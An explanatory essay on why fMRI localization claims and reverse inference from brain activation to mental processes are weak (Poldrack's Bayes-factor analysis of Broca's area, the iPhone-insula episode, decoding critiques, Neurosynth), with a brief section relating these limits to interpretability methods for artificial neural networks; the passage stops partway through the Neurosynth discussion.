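# Reverse inference and resolution limits in fMRI claims of localized function, and their recurrence in AI interpretability

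## What fMRI measures and what a localization claim says

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks local changes in blood oxygen in the brain. Neuroscientists have treated these changes as an indirect sign of neural activity since the early 1990s. One of fMRI's main uses is localization, the attempt to find which part of the brain handles language, pain, faces or some other capacity. Logothetis (2008), in *What we can do and what we cannot do with fMRI*, found more than 19,000 papers on fMRI, about 43% of which explored localization. Researchers who study artificial neural networks now make claims of the same form about parts of those networks and meet some of the same difficulties.

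In its popular form, a localization claim infers that a subject felt X because region Z was active. Lindstrom (2011), a branding consultant, made such a claim in a New York Times opinion piece, *You Love Your iPhone. Literally*. He had scanned eight men and eight women while they heard or watched a ringing, vibrating iPhone. The insula, a fold of cortex hidden beneath the side of the brain, became active. He described the insula as "associated with feelings of love and compassion" and concluded that the subjects loved their phones.

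The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack and colleagues answered with a letter, which 45 neuroscientists signed, according to Scientific American's *Suspect Science*. Poldrack posted the full text online as *NYT Letter to the Editor* (2011). It points out that the insula is active in as many as a third of all brain imaging studies, and that in decision-making studies its activity is associated more often with negative emotions than with positive ones. Some of the signatories had protested in 2007 about a similar article, on voters' reactions to presidential candidates. Poldrack compared the voter study to astrology in *Growing Pain for fMRI*, a news feature on that episode.

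Between the firing of neurons and the sentence "they loved their iPhones" lie at least six steps:

1. The ringing phone changes the input to neurons in the insula, and perhaps their firing.
2. The change in activity alters the tissue's demand for energy, and blood flow responds.
3. The scanner registers the resulting change in blood oxygen, summed over small blocks of tissue.
4. An analyst compares the signal with the signal in some other condition, and usually averages over subjects.
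5. The analyst gives the blocks that pass a statistical threshold an anatomical name, "insula".
6. Someone recalls that the insula was active in earlier studies of love, and concludes that the subjects felt love.

The letter addresses step 6, the weakest step in the iPhone claim. The earlier steps are less certain than a coloured map makes them look.

### The blood-oxygen signal and the voxel

When neurons in a patch of cortex become more active, blood flow to the patch rises by more than their oxygen consumption does. This leaves less deoxygenated haemoglobin in the blood there, which raises the magnetic resonance signal. *Characterising the Diffusion Functional Signature of Negative BOLD With Interleaved TMS‐fMRI* summarizes this standard account of the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. The response is slow, peaking about six seconds after the event that triggers it, according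 to *Multimodal Imaging of Human Brain Activity*, and it depends on blood volume and vessel geometry as well as on the neurons.

At each time point, the scanner records one value per voxel, the smallest volume of tissue it measures separately. Voxels are now typically 2 to 3 mm on a side. Voxels in older studies were larger. Logothetis calculated an average volume of 55 mm³ from the 300 most-cited cognitive fMRI studies, and estimated that a voxel of that size contains 5.5 million neurons, at least 22 billion synapses and 220 km of axons.

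The neuron count is probably too high. It implies 100,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, but the same article gives a density of 20,000 to 30,000, which would make 1.1 to 1.65 million per voxel. The article also gives 90,000 to 100,000 neurons under one square millimetre of cortical surface, so it may have used this surface density as a volume density by mistake. At the human average of 44,000 per cubic millimetre in BioNumbers' *Neuronal density in the neocortex*, the old voxel holds about 2.4 million neurons, a 3 mm cube about 1.2 million and a 2 mm cube about 350,000. The correction changes little for the argument, because a voxel holds hundreds of thousands of neurons or more on any of these estimates. Most analysts also blur the image before they test it, which Logothetis estimates often makes the effective volume two or three times larger.

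### Subtraction

In fMRI, calling a brain region "active" means that it is more active in one condition than in another. *fMRI Beyond the Clinic* describes a simple design in which a subject lies still for thirty seconds, performs a task for thirty seconds and lies still again, and the analyst compares task with rest in every voxel. Rest is a poor comparison for studying a specific process, because looking at a face differs from lying idle in many ways. Researchers therefore choose a control task that resembles the target task as closely as possible except for the process they are studying, and subtract the control activity from the target activity. For example, subtracting the response to pictures of household objects from the response to pictures of faces should remove whatever the brain does for any picture and leave what it does for faces.

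Subtraction relies on what psychologists call pure insertion, which is the assumption that a single mental process can be added to a task without changing the others. Logothetis considers this assumption untenable in many cases. Even where it holds for mental processes, it should fail for neurons, because their responses do not simply add up. He adds that most imaging studies contain no formal task analysis to show that the subtraction isolates the intended process.

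One of his examples shows how a careful subtraction can go wrong. In monkeys, most neurons in a visual area called V5 respond to a particular direction of motion. To look for such neurons in people, researchers used an illusion in which a still picture seems to drift one way after a person has watched movement the other way for a long time. The V5 signal from a still picture was larger after movement in one direction, which produces the illusion, than after movement in both directions, which does not. The researchers took the difference as evidence of direction-selective neurons. But an illusion also attracts attention, and attention by itself raises the BOLD signal. A later study equalized attention in the two conditions by giving subjects a second visual task, and the difference vanished. The subtraction had therefore not detected direction-selective neurons, although human V5 may well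 contain them.

Lindstrom's article mentions no control condition, so a reader cannot tell whether the insula responded to the iPhone, to any ringing phone or to any sudden noise.

### Mass activity

Logothetis's main argument is that the BOLD signal reflects the mass activity of everything in a voxel, so even if the subtraction is clean and a voxel really is more active in the target task, it does not follow that neurons there fired more and sent more output to the rest of the brain. He argues that better scanners would not solve this problem.

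Across the full depth of the cortex, less than 5% of the synapses on its main output cells come from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses. Nearly all the rest come from other cortical cells, which excite one another in loops that inhibitory neurons keep in check. Excitation and inhibition can therefore rise in proportion. The extra synaptic activity uses more energy and so increases blood flow, but the region's output may hardly change. These balanced changes may well be how attention or arousal adjusts a region's sensitivity, and on a scan they look like any other activation.

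Experiments in cats give direct evidence that inhibition uses energy. One nucleus in the cat's auditory brainstem receives excitation from one ear and inhibition from the other. After surgeons deafened the ear that supplies excitation, a pure tone delivered only inhibition to a band of tissue in the nucleus. Metabolism in that band rose, as measured by glucose uptake rather than BOLD. A more telling study recorded from monkeys with electrodes and fMRI at the same time. At some moments, firing had stopped entirely, but the local field potential, a slower voltage that mostly reflects input and local processing, still responded to the stimulus. The BOLD response was undiminished at those moments.

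Researchers disagree about how often the BOLD signal diverges from neuronal firing. *Persistent Activity During Working Memory From Front to Back* points out that in the original monkey data, BOLD correlated strongly with firing (r² = 0.73) as well as with the field potential (r² = 0.91), though people tend to forget the firing result. By that account, the two separate cleanly only when drugs block firing artificially. However, *Stimulus-induced dissociation of neuronal firing rates and local field potential gamma power* reports a clean separation using ordinary pictures. Plaid patterns produced more firing in the monkey's primary visual cortex than simple gratings did, but weaker fast rhythms in the field potential, and BOLD followed the rhythms.

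Some of the best human evidence is more favourable to fMRI. In *A tight relationship between BOLD fMRI activation/deactivation and increase/decrease in single neuron*, Laurent, Jacques and colleagues (2025) recorded from individual cells in two epilepsy patients with electrodes implanted in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain. One electrode lay in a part where faces raise the BOLD signal relative to objects, and 40 of its 45 face-selective neurons fired more for faces. The other lay in a neighbouring part where faces lower the signal, and 95 of its 99 fired less for them. The match is close, but it rests on one patient per region and on a simple visual contrast, where a region's input and output are most likely to rise and fall together. Logothetis was most worried about regions further from the senses, where feedback may dominate.

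A broader doubt arose in December 2025 from a study by Epp and colleagues, who estimated oxygen consumption along with BOLD in about 40 volunteers. Their university's announcement, TUM's *40 percent of MRI signals do not correspond to actual brain activity* (2025), said that a raised signal went with reduced activity in around 40% of cases. The evidence does not support this. In a reanalysis of the data, *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*, the oxygen estimates varied so much between people that 77.2% of voxels showed no reliable change. Among voxels where BOLD rose, 26% showed a reliable rise in oxygen use and 0.4% a reliable fall. A simulation cited in the reanalysis produced a mismatch of about 40% from noise alone, even though the two underlying signals agreed perfectly. One reviewer fairly objected that, when a voxel shows no reliable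 change, the analysis cannot distinguish noise from a true absence of metabolic change. Falls in BOLD remain hard to interpret whichever analysis is right.

Activation usually accompanies more firing, at least in sensory tasks, but the scan alone does not show whether a particular case is an exception. Finer voxels help fMRI tell neighbouring populations apart, but they do little to identify such exceptions. The voxel that Logothetis thought might be optimal for most questions, 0.7 by 0.7 by 1 mm, would still contain about 20,000 neurons, both excitatory and inhibitory.

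### Four meanings of "localized"

A researcher who writes that X is localized in region Z may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

The weakest claim is that Z is *active during* X. A good subtraction supports this claim, within the limits just described. This is forward inference, in which the experimenter knows which process the subject is engaged in and asks what activity it produces, P(activity | process).

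A stronger claim is that Z is *active only during* X. No contrast between two tasks can establish that, because Z might respond just as strongly to many untested tasks. Testing the claim requires a broad sample of other tasks, and in practice the result is a degree of selectivity, meaning how much more often Z is active when X is engaged than when it is not. One source of such data is a meta-analytic database, which collects activation coordinates and labels or words from thousands of published studies.

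The iPhone claim relies on reverse inference from observed activity to a mental process, so it depends on how selective the activity is for that process. The probability of the process given the activity, P(process | activity), depends on the base rate of the process, or how common it was before the scan, and on the Bayes factor, P(activity | process) / P(activity | no process), by which the scan multiplies the odds of the process. If the insula is active in a third of studies whatever their topic, the Bayes factor cannot be much above three, even if love activated the insula every time.

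Z may also *carry information about* X. The usual evidence for this is pattern decoding, which fMRI papers call MVPA. Researchers train a classifier to tell two conditions apart from the activity of many voxels, then test it on scans it has not seen. Decoding can succeed even if the region is equally active in both conditions, or less active for X. The second patient of Laurent and colleagues illustrates the latter case, since a neuron that stops firing for faces distinguishes them from objects as well as one that fires strongly. However, Logothetis warns that two distinguishable patterns across voxels need not come from two kinds of neural population. A classifier may also use information that the brain never uses.

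Finally, Z may be *needed for* X. Only interference can show this, as when X is lost after a stroke damages Z or stimulation disrupts it. Neurocritic (2011) wrote in *New York Times on Addiction and The Insula* that Lindstrom would have to show that people with strokes in the insula can no longer love their iPhones. Even that result would not settle where X takes place. People can no longer read print after their optic nerves are cut, but this doesn't show that reading takes place in the optic nerves.

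All four claims depend on knowing where Z is. Researchers often fix this in advance with a region of interest, a set of voxels that they analyse together. They can take the region from an anatomical atlas or find it in each person with a functional localizer, a short standard test run before the main experiment. Laurent and colleagues used a localizer for faces. They showed objects six times a second for almost seven minutes, with a two-second burst of faces mixed in every nine seconds, and counted a voxel as face-selective if its signal rose or fell in step with that nine-second cycle.

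### The same claims about artificial networks

An artificial neural network, such as the language model behind a chatbot, passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called its activation vector, and passes it to the next. A unit is one artificial neuron, or one coordinate of an activation vector, and is the closest equivalent of a single brain cell. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, usually a weighted combination of many units, that researchers interpret as representing a concept. To find features, they often use a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the activations, making it the counterpart of pattern decoding. Ablation means removing or silencing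 a component to see how behaviour changes. It resembles the damage from a stroke, except that the researcher chooses the target and can undo the damage. A null model is a comparison system known to lack the mechanism being studied, such as a network with random weights, and it shows what results a method gives when there is nothing to find. Steps 2 and 3 of the iPhone chain have no equivalent here, because a researcher with access to the network can read every unit exactly, without relying on a blood signal. Step 6, which goes from the activity to the name of a mental process or concept, still applies.

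## Broca's area: inferring language from activation

Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, takes its name from Paul Broca, the nineteenth-century surgeon who linked damage there to the loss of speech. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), Poldrack calculated that activation there should slightly raise our confidence that a task involves language. If the area becomes active while a volunteer in a scanner solves a picture puzzle, the activation is only weak evidence that she is talking herself through it.

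He was worried about a pattern of reasoning that he found all over the discussion sections of imaging papers, his own included:

1. In this study, area Z was active during task A.
2. In other studies, area Z was active when people were supposedly using mental process X.
3. So task A engages process X.

Researchers often use this argument only to explain an unexpected activation, after looking up what other studies found in that region. But sometimes a paper's main conclusion depends on it. In one of Poldrack's examples, players in an economic game could punish others who had cheated them, and punishing activated the dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain that also responds to rewards. The researchers concluded that punishing cheats is rewarding. In another, the striatum of mother rats was more active when their pups suckled than when the rats received cocaine, and the researchers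 concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine".

As deduction, this is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. The same fallacy appears in the argument "If it is raining, there are clouds; there are clouds; therefore it is raining," whose conclusion would follow only if clouds never appeared without rain. Likewise, step 3 would follow only if Z were never active without X.

An invalid argument can still supply evidence, and Bayes' theorem gives the amount:

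P(X | Z) = P(Z | X) P(X) / [P(Z | X) P(X) + P(Z | not X) P(not X)]

P(X) is the prior probability that the task engages X, before anyone looks at the scan. P(X | Z) is the posterior probability, given that Z is active. The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the Bayes factor, P(Z | X) / P(Z | not X).

Poldrack illustrates the theorem with the weather. Say it rains on 20% of days, clouds appear on 30%, and it never rains without clouds. On a cloudy day the probability of rain is then 0.2 / 0.3, or 0.67. Clouds are good evidence of rain here because only one dry day in eight has them, which makes the Bayes factor 8.

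### The BrainMap count

P(Z | not X) is the hard quantity to find for a brain region, because nobody has tested the region on everything else people can do. Poldrack estimated it from BrainMap, a meta-analytic database that in September 2005 held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. He placed a 20 mm wide cube around a point in the upper part of Broca's area, which an earlier study had found active both when people attended to the sounds of words and when they attended to their meanings. He then counted the comparisons with an activation inside the cube.

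| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Activation in the cube | 166 | 199 |
| No activation in the cube | 703 | 2,154 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 |
| Share with an activation | 0.191 | 0.085 |

Dividing the first share by the second gives a Bayes factor of about 2.3 (2.26 before rounding). By a convention that goes back to the statistician Harold Jeffreys, a factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, one between 3 and 10 is moderate, and one above 10 is strong. The evidence here is weak even after allowing for sampling error. The 95% interval would run from about 1.9 to 2.7 if the comparisons were independent, and it should be somewhat wider because many comparisons come from the same paper.

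What the activation then shows about a particular task depends on the prior.

| Probability of language before the scan | Probability after an activation |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 0.27 (language's share of the database) | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |

The middle row can be interpreted without a theorem. Of the 365 comparisons that activated the cube, 166 (45%) were about language, so more than half of the activations in a region famous for language came from studies of something else.

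Poldrack's probability of 0.69 assumes a prior of 0.5. He notes that people mostly use reverse inference for processes that the task does not directly manipulate, and the prior for these is low. If the prior probability that the volunteer with the puzzle was using language is 10%, the activation raises it to only about 20%. Reaching 95% confidence would take a Bayes factor of 171, or 19 from a prior of 0.5. The database's base rate is no better a guide to the volunteer's prior than 0.5, because it reflects what researchers chose to study.

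The table also shows that a lack of activation is only weak evidence against language. About 81% of language comparisons have no activation in the cube, against 92% of the others, so a null result multiplies the odds of language by 0.88. The 81% doesn't prove that Broca's area is usually inactive during language, because subtracting one language task from another cancels out whatever the region does in both, and the result still counts as a language comparison. The 0.191 is the rate at which studies with this label report an activation there, which is only a rough estimate of P(activity | process).

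### Larger regions are less selective

Poldrack repeated the search with cubes of other sizes around the same point. The last two columns below apply his factors to two of the priors used above.

| Width of cube | Bayes factor | Posterior from 0.1 | Posterior from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 4.5 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| 12 mm | 2.4 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| 20 mm | 2.3 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 40 mm | 1.7 | 0.16 | 0.63 |

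The Bayes factor falls because a comparison counts as a hit if it has an activation anywhere in the cube. Doubling the cube's width multiplies its volume by eight, and the added tissue includes activations from studies of all kinds. A cube around the whole brain would catch nearly every comparison, whatever its topic, so both rates would be close to 1, as would the Bayes factor. A large cube can also include neighbouring areas with different functions, which later studies found even within Broca's area.

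Researchers often reason from regions as large as the least informative ones in this table. One standard atlas gives the part of the frontal lobe commonly equated with Broca's area a volume of 20,104 mm³, equal to a cube about 27 mm wide. Activation somewhere in Broca's area is therefore weaker evidence of language processing than activation at a specific point would be.

The value of 4.5 for the smallest cube is less reliable than the direction of the trend, though. That cube has 1/125 of the volume of the 20 mm one. If activations were spread evenly through the larger cube, the smaller one would contain only a handful of the 365 hits, and a ratio of two such small counts can easily be off by a factor of two.

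### What the labels leave out

Poldrack thought the most important limitation of his analysis was its broad category of "language". BrainMap's coders sorted studies of cognition under headings such as attention, language, memory, music, reasoning, space and time, and divided language into orthography, phonology, semantics, speech and syntax. A psychologist with a theory of how people parse sentences needs finer categories, and the mind may not divide along these lines. The labels also describe what a study was about, which can differ from what its subjects did. If some of the people in the 2,353 "other" comparisons were silently naming pictures or rehearsing instructions, the region's true selectivity for language is higher than the estimated 2.3. Poldrack wanted a consortium to draw up a detailed "cognitive ontology", an agreed list of mental processes, modeled on the Gene Ontology in genetics.

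Better labels might also solve the problem, if regions only seem to do many things because researchers describe them badly. Klein, in *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses*, examines such a proposal by Cathy Price and Karl Friston. Part of the left fusiform gyrus responds more to words than to checkerboards, and one group named its function "visual word form identification". But this area is also active when people name pictures or patches of colour, and when blind people read Braille words. Price and Friston suggested a label that covers all these cases, "sensorimotor integration". With that label, reverse inference becomes deductively valid, because the area is never active without sensorimotor integration.

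Klein objects that the certainty comes only from the label being so general. Nearly all of the cortex integrates sensation and movement at some level of description, so no theory of reading could conflict with the finding. He compares the patch to a piston in a truck with an engine brake, where the piston sometimes drives the truck and sometimes slows it down. A description that covers both, such as "it affects the truck's speed", is true of everything under the hood. This criticism seems right for that label, but it doesn't show that every general label will be empty, and some labels can fail an empirical test. Klein describes a 2010 study by Agatha Lenartowicz and colleagues, who collected BrainMap activations for several supposed components of mental control and trained a classifier to tell them apart. Response selection, response inhibition and working memory had fairly distinct patterns.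 Task switching did not, which is some reason to doubt that it is a separate process.

### Love of a phone, and emotion in moral judgment

Lindstrom's claim that people love their iPhones follows the three steps, with the insula as Z and love as X. The protest letter's figure of one third is for the whole insula. Poldrack's lecture slides, *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, give up to 20% for some single voxels within it. The two figures are compatible because a whole region contains more activations than any one of its voxels. Even at 20%, the Bayes factor can't be much above 5. If love of a phone had a prior probability of 0.05 and love activated the voxel every time, the posterior would be about 0.2.

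The slides also quote the 2007 newspaper article about voters, which interpreted insula activity at the sight of the politician John Edwards as a sign of disgust. Within four years, the same newspaper had published claims that insula activity indicates disgust and that it indicates love.

Lindstrom defended himself in a comment under Poldrack's *Signers of letter to the editor of the New York Times* (2011), writing that the company that did the scanning had used "standardized answering methods and completely reproducible results". Another commenter, Jared Van Snellenberg, replied with a counterexample. Pictures of a person's mother reproducibly activate the fusiform gyrus, and so do pictures of President Obama, but it would be wrong to infer that people take Obama for their mother, because the region responds to faces in general.

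In 2001, the moral psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues made a more careful inference. They scanned people who were considering two kinds of moral dilemma. In a typical "impersonal" dilemma, pulling a lever diverts a runaway train so that it kills one worker instead of five. In a typical "personal" one, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a footbridge into the train's path. People accept pulling the lever more readily. Greene's team suspected that the thought of pushing someone provokes an emotional reaction. During personal dilemmas, they found more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, the posterior cingulate and the angular gyrus, areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion. The team concluded that moral judgments differ systematically in how much they engage emotion. This finding became a foundation of the dual-process theory, in which a fast emotional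 process competes with slow reasoning.

Poldrack cites this study as an example of how to strengthen a reverse inference. The researchers had also timed the answers. For personal dilemmas, people took longer to call the harmful act appropriate than to call it inappropriate, and for impersonal ones the pattern reversed. If the delay comes from overcoming an emotional reaction, it is a separate reason to believe that emotion is involved, which raises the prior. If the prior rose from 0.5 to 0.8, an activation with a Bayes factor of 2.3 would then bring the probability to 0.9.

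The brain half of the argument looks weaker today. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, point out that researchers now discuss the supposed emotion areas as part of the default mode network, a set of regions that is typically most active when people have no task to do. Some recent work links activity in this network to how much detail people are holding in mind, but finds no link to the emotional tone of the experience. Klein suggests instead that the two kinds of dilemma may make different demands on people's ability to imagine themselves in someone else's position, since much the same regions are active whenever they do so. On either account, P(activity | no emotion) is too high for the activation to be strong evidence of emotion.

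Quinlan and Cohen also object that the 2001 scans compared types of dilemma, not types of answer, so they could not show that emotion produced the refusals. Greene's team did compare answers in a 2004 study and found that an area they associated with emotion was more active when people accepted the harmful act for the greater good, the reverse of what a simple version of the theory predicts. The team replied that the result ruled out only an "overly simple view" of the two processes. Quinlan and Cohen call this post hoc, and they have a point, because if the theory can accommodate greater activity with either answer, neither result supports it.

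They go further and call the theory's foundational support from neuroscience apparently invalid. That goes too far if it includes the evidence from brain damage, which they discuss themselves. Six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, were more willing than matched controls to endorse acts like pushing the man. This is evidence about what the tissue is needed for, and it doesn't depend on lists of earlier activations. But its meaning is disputed. Critics said the damage included an area to which the theory had assigned reasoning, so the patients should have become less willing. Greene answered that the damage had removed the emotional reaction and left the reasoning areas intact. Choosing between these readings requires knowing what each area does, which the scans were supposed to show.

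### Asking a narrower question

By 2013 the phrase "reverse inference fallacy" had become common in peer reviews, which annoyed Poldrack. In *Is reverse inference a fallacy?* (2013), he said that he would never use the phrase in a review and had never called the practice wholly fallacious. He was responding to a paper by Florian Hutzler, who argued that reverse inference works much better than its reputation suggests if researchers estimate all the probabilities within a single task.

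Hutzler's argument is mathematically correct. The 0.085 in Poldrack's table is an average over every non-language comparison in BrainMap, most of which have nothing to do with picture puzzles. If, in a long series of studies of the same puzzle, the cube were active for 19% of solvers who use language and 2% of those who don't, the Bayes factor would be 9.5 instead of 2.3 for the same brain region.

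Poldrack accepted the analysis but objected that people hardly ever use reverse inference this way. They use it when a task is new and they don't know what to expect, so they have no earlier studies of that task to consult. He thought Hutzler had, in effect, supported his point. The imagined puzzle studies also need an independent way to tell which solvers used language, and a researcher who had one would have less need of the scan.

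Klein puts the same idea as a valid argument. If region R performs function F in context C, and the new task falls within C, then activity in R during the new task shows that F is engaged. The weak premise is that the new task falls within C, which researchers dispute even for simple tasks. When one group found that part of the fusiform gyrus responds more to faces than to houses, it took this as support for a specialized face module. Another group examined the same contrast and saw one recognition process that faces and houses engage to different degrees. The groups disagreed about whether seeing a face and seeing a house are two kinds of task or one, and the fMRI data could not settle the question.

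The philosopher Edouard Machery narrows the question differently. He proposes comparing P(activity | X) with P(activity | Y), where Y is a named rival process, rather than asking whether the task engages X or anything else at all. Calzavarini and Cevolani note in their survey of the defences, in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, that this removes the need for a prior. The comparison also fits how psychologists often work, with two theories of a task that disagree about one step.

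Whether Machery's method helps depends on which processes are compared. If the alternative to language activates the cube in 2% of studies, the ratio is about 9.5 in favour of language. If the alternative activates it in 19%, the ratio is 1 and the scan cannot distinguish between them. Activation in Greene's areas might distinguish emotion from arithmetic quite well but not from vivid imagination. A ratio of 9.5 also shows only that the scan favours one process over the other. If the true explanation is a third process that was not included, the comparison can still favour one of the two. The method is sound for choosing between two theories when there is independent reason to think that one of them is true. It would not have helped Lindstrom, who compared love with addiction and did not consider that a ringing phone might merely be startling.

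### Inference to a hypothesis

Poldrack suggested in passing that reverse inference is a case of abduction, the philosopher Charles Peirce's term for reasoning from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. Calzavarini and Cevolani develop this idea by distinguishing a weak use of abduction, which only picks out a hypothesis worth testing, from a strong use, which gives reason to accept the best available explanation. In their view, much of the criticism of reverse inference applies only to the strong use.

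One of their examples of the weak use is a study in which Sarah Genon and colleagues divided part of the left premotor cortex into five areas and used BrainMap to find which tasks were most likely, given activity in each. For one area, the list included explicit long-term memory, imagining objects or scenes, and deception. No existing label covered all of these, so the team proposed a new one, which they later described as "sequential processing". The label may turn out to be as empty as Klein thinks "sensorimotor integration" is, but they offered it as speculation, and other researchers can test it experimentally.

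The strong use needs a rule for deciding which explanation is best, and Calzavarini and Cevolani found neuroscientists using two rules without discussing the difference. Some pick the process with the highest posterior probability, and others the one with the highest Bayes factor. Poldrack's table shows that the two rules can support different conclusions. If a task almost certainly involves language, with a prior of 0.9, and the cube shows no activation, the result counts slightly against language, but the posterior is still 0.89. For the picture puzzle, with its prior of 0.1, activation counts in favour of language, but the posterior is only 0.20. "The scan supports language" and "the volunteer was probably using language" are different claims, and writers can switch between them within a sentence of a discussion section.

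Calzavarini and Cevolani conclude that wholesale scepticism about strong reverse inference is premature, since nobody has yet worked out the best rule. They may be right, but a better rule would still have to work with the same activation rates, which for Broca's area are 0.191 and 0.085. The weak use is easier to defend. It would allow most of the passing remarks about unexpected activations that first bothered Poldrack, provided that the authors present them as guesses, but it would not justify Lindstrom's conclusion or Greene's.

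### Decoding as a remedy

Activation in several regions together may be strong evidence even when each region alone is weak evidence. Three independent regions, each with a Bayes factor of 2.3, would multiply the odds by about 12. Real regions are far from independent, so the gain is smaller, but this is the basic reason to look at patterns. In his slides, Poldrack presents pattern decoding as the formal replacement for a researcher's memory of the literature. The classifier's error rate on new scans directly measures how well the task can be inferred from brain activity, at least for the tasks it was trained to distinguish.

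Poldrack had already tried this on a large scale with Yaroslav Halchenko and Stephen Hanson. In 2009 they trained classifiers to recognize mental states in people whose brain data had not been used for training. They also analysed the similarities between the patterns for different tasks, hoping to find the dimensions along which the mind really divides. The study thus tried to address both the selectivity problem and the labelling problem.

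Critics often cite one of its results. When the team gave the classifier only a small neighbourhood of voxels at a time, dozens of separate cortical regions each supported successful classification, at rates of 30 to 50%. Weiskopf's *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind* argues that this cannot mean that each region carries out the processes that distinguish the tasks. Weiskopf's *What Decoding Can't Do* describes a more extreme case, in which a study decoded reinforcement (whether the subject had just received a reward or a penalty) from 30% of all voxels in the brain.

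Weiskopf draws a distinction that Poldrack's three steps leave implicit. In *predictive* reverse inference, activity in Z reliably indicates that X is happening. In *functional* reverse inference, it indicates X because Z carries out X. Hippocampus size, for example, can help diagnose Alzheimer's disease, but a small hippocampus does not cause the disease. Decoding supports predictive inference very well. Researchers often draw functional conclusions from it too, and Weiskopf gives several reasons why these do not follow.

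A classifier uses any difference in activation that helps it tell tasks apart. If one task requires a button press with the left hand and another with the right, the classifier can separate them by motor cortex activity alone, whatever mental processes the experimenter meant to study. Excluding motor cortex from the analysis solves that problem, but it doesn't help when the incidental information lies in the region under study.

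The weights that a classifier assigns to voxels are also a poor guide to where the information is. Suppose one region carries a signal mixed with noise, and a second carries only the same noise. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first to cancel the noise, so it may give the second region twice the weight of the first. Critics reply that this happens only when the signal is weak relative to the noise. Weiskopf answers that researchers often don't know how weak the signal is in brain scans. The map of weights can also change from one run to the next. In one study, as the researchers adjusted a setting to raise the map's reproducibility from a correlation of 0 to 0.5, accuracy fell from about 72% to 50%.

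Decoding also doesn't solve the problem that one region can do many things. Weiskopf discusses an experiment by André Knops and colleagues, who trained a classifier on part of the parietal lobe to tell leftward from rightward eye movements, which it did with about 70% accuracy. They then applied it unchanged to scans of the same people doing arithmetic, counting addition as "right" and subtraction as "left". It was correct about 55% of the time overall, 61% for addition and 49% for subtraction. The researchers concluded that the region takes part in both activities. If it does, a "right" pattern in a new scan could come from an eye movement, from addition or from something the two have in common, and the pattern alone doesn't show which. The effect is also small, and accuracy for subtraction was no better than chance.

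Guillermo Del Pinal and Marco Nathan, whom Weiskopf is mainly answering, want to use decoding to find out which of two processes a disputed task engages, wherever in the brain it happens, rather than to map functions. They point out that a classifier trained within a single experiment avoids the risky comparison with other people's studies. This is Hutzler's approach applied to patterns instead of regions, and it has the same drawback. *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition*, a 2017 study, reports that the accuracy of such classifiers usually comes with "high context-specificity", and that there was little evidence that they carry over to new sites, designs or groups of people. Even within one experiment, a classifier learns to predict the label the experimenter gave each scan. If the label is "language task", a correct prediction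 shows that the brain was in the state this task produces, but not which of the many things people do during a language task produced that state.

Weiskopf proposes using decoding to choose targets and then testing them by other means. In one study he cites, researchers could use activity in regions all along the visual pathway on the underside of the brain to decode whether a person was looking at something animate. They then tested whether each region's activity was related to how quickly people categorized the pictures, and found this relationship in only some of the regions.

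## The anterior cingulate and pain: inference from a database of studies

Poldrack's count for Broca's area covered one region and one mental process, and it relied on coders who sorted hundreds of papers by hand. In 2011 the psychologist Tal Yarkoni, with Poldrack and three others, released Neurosynth, a meta-analytic database that runs a similar count automatically for every voxel in the brain and for thousands of words. Anyone could use it to look up a rough figure for P(activity | no process). In 2015 two psychologists at UCLA used Neurosynth to argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC) is selective for pain. Yarkoni replied that Neurosynth did not support that conclusion.

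The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC) is a strip of cortex on the inner face of each hemisphere, just above the band of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. It is a hard case for reverse inference because so many tasks activate it. Researchers have proposed that it handles pain, emotion, working memory, self-control, detecting conflict between competing responses, and detecting anything salient (attention-grabbing).

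### How Neurosynth works

According to Neurosynth's *Frequently Asked Questions* and the slides of a co-author, Nichols, in *Large-scale automated synthesis of human functional neuroimaging data*, the software goes through these steps:

1. It takes the web version of a published article and extracts everything in the tables that looks like an activation coordinate, a position (x, y, z) in a standard brain atlas.
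2. It counts the words in the article (in later versions, in the abstract) and tags the article with the frequent ones. In the first version, a word had to occur more than once per thousand words.
3. It marks a voxel as active in a study if the study reports a coordinate within 10 mm of it.
4. For each term, such as "pain", it separates the studies that use the term from those that don't, and compares how often each voxel is active in the two groups.

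The first version covered 3,489 articles and 100,953 coordinates. By June 2015 there were 10,903 studies.

The website showed two maps for each term. The "forward inference" map marked voxels that were active more consistently in studies using the term than they would be if activations were scattered evenly through the grey matter. A region that is active in nearly every kind of task therefore appears on many forward maps. The "reverse inference" map corrected for this by marking voxels that were active more often in studies with the term than in studies without it. Both maps showed z-scores, which measure how surprising the data would be if there were no effect.

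Neurosynth can also calculate the probability that a study uses a term, given activation at a voxel. NBCLab's *Appendix II*, a guide to the method, describes the calculation, which is Poldrack's with a prior that the user chooses. The default prior is 0.5, which assumes that any given term, such as "pain" or "memory", appears in half of all studies. NBCLab calls this "a poor prediction" of how often a mental process occurs, but says the results may still serve as estimates of effect size. They can do so because a prior of 0.5 makes the prior odds 1, so the posterior odds equal the Bayes factor. A posterior of 0.75 corresponds to a Bayes factor of 3, and one of 0.82 to a Bayes factor of about 4.6.

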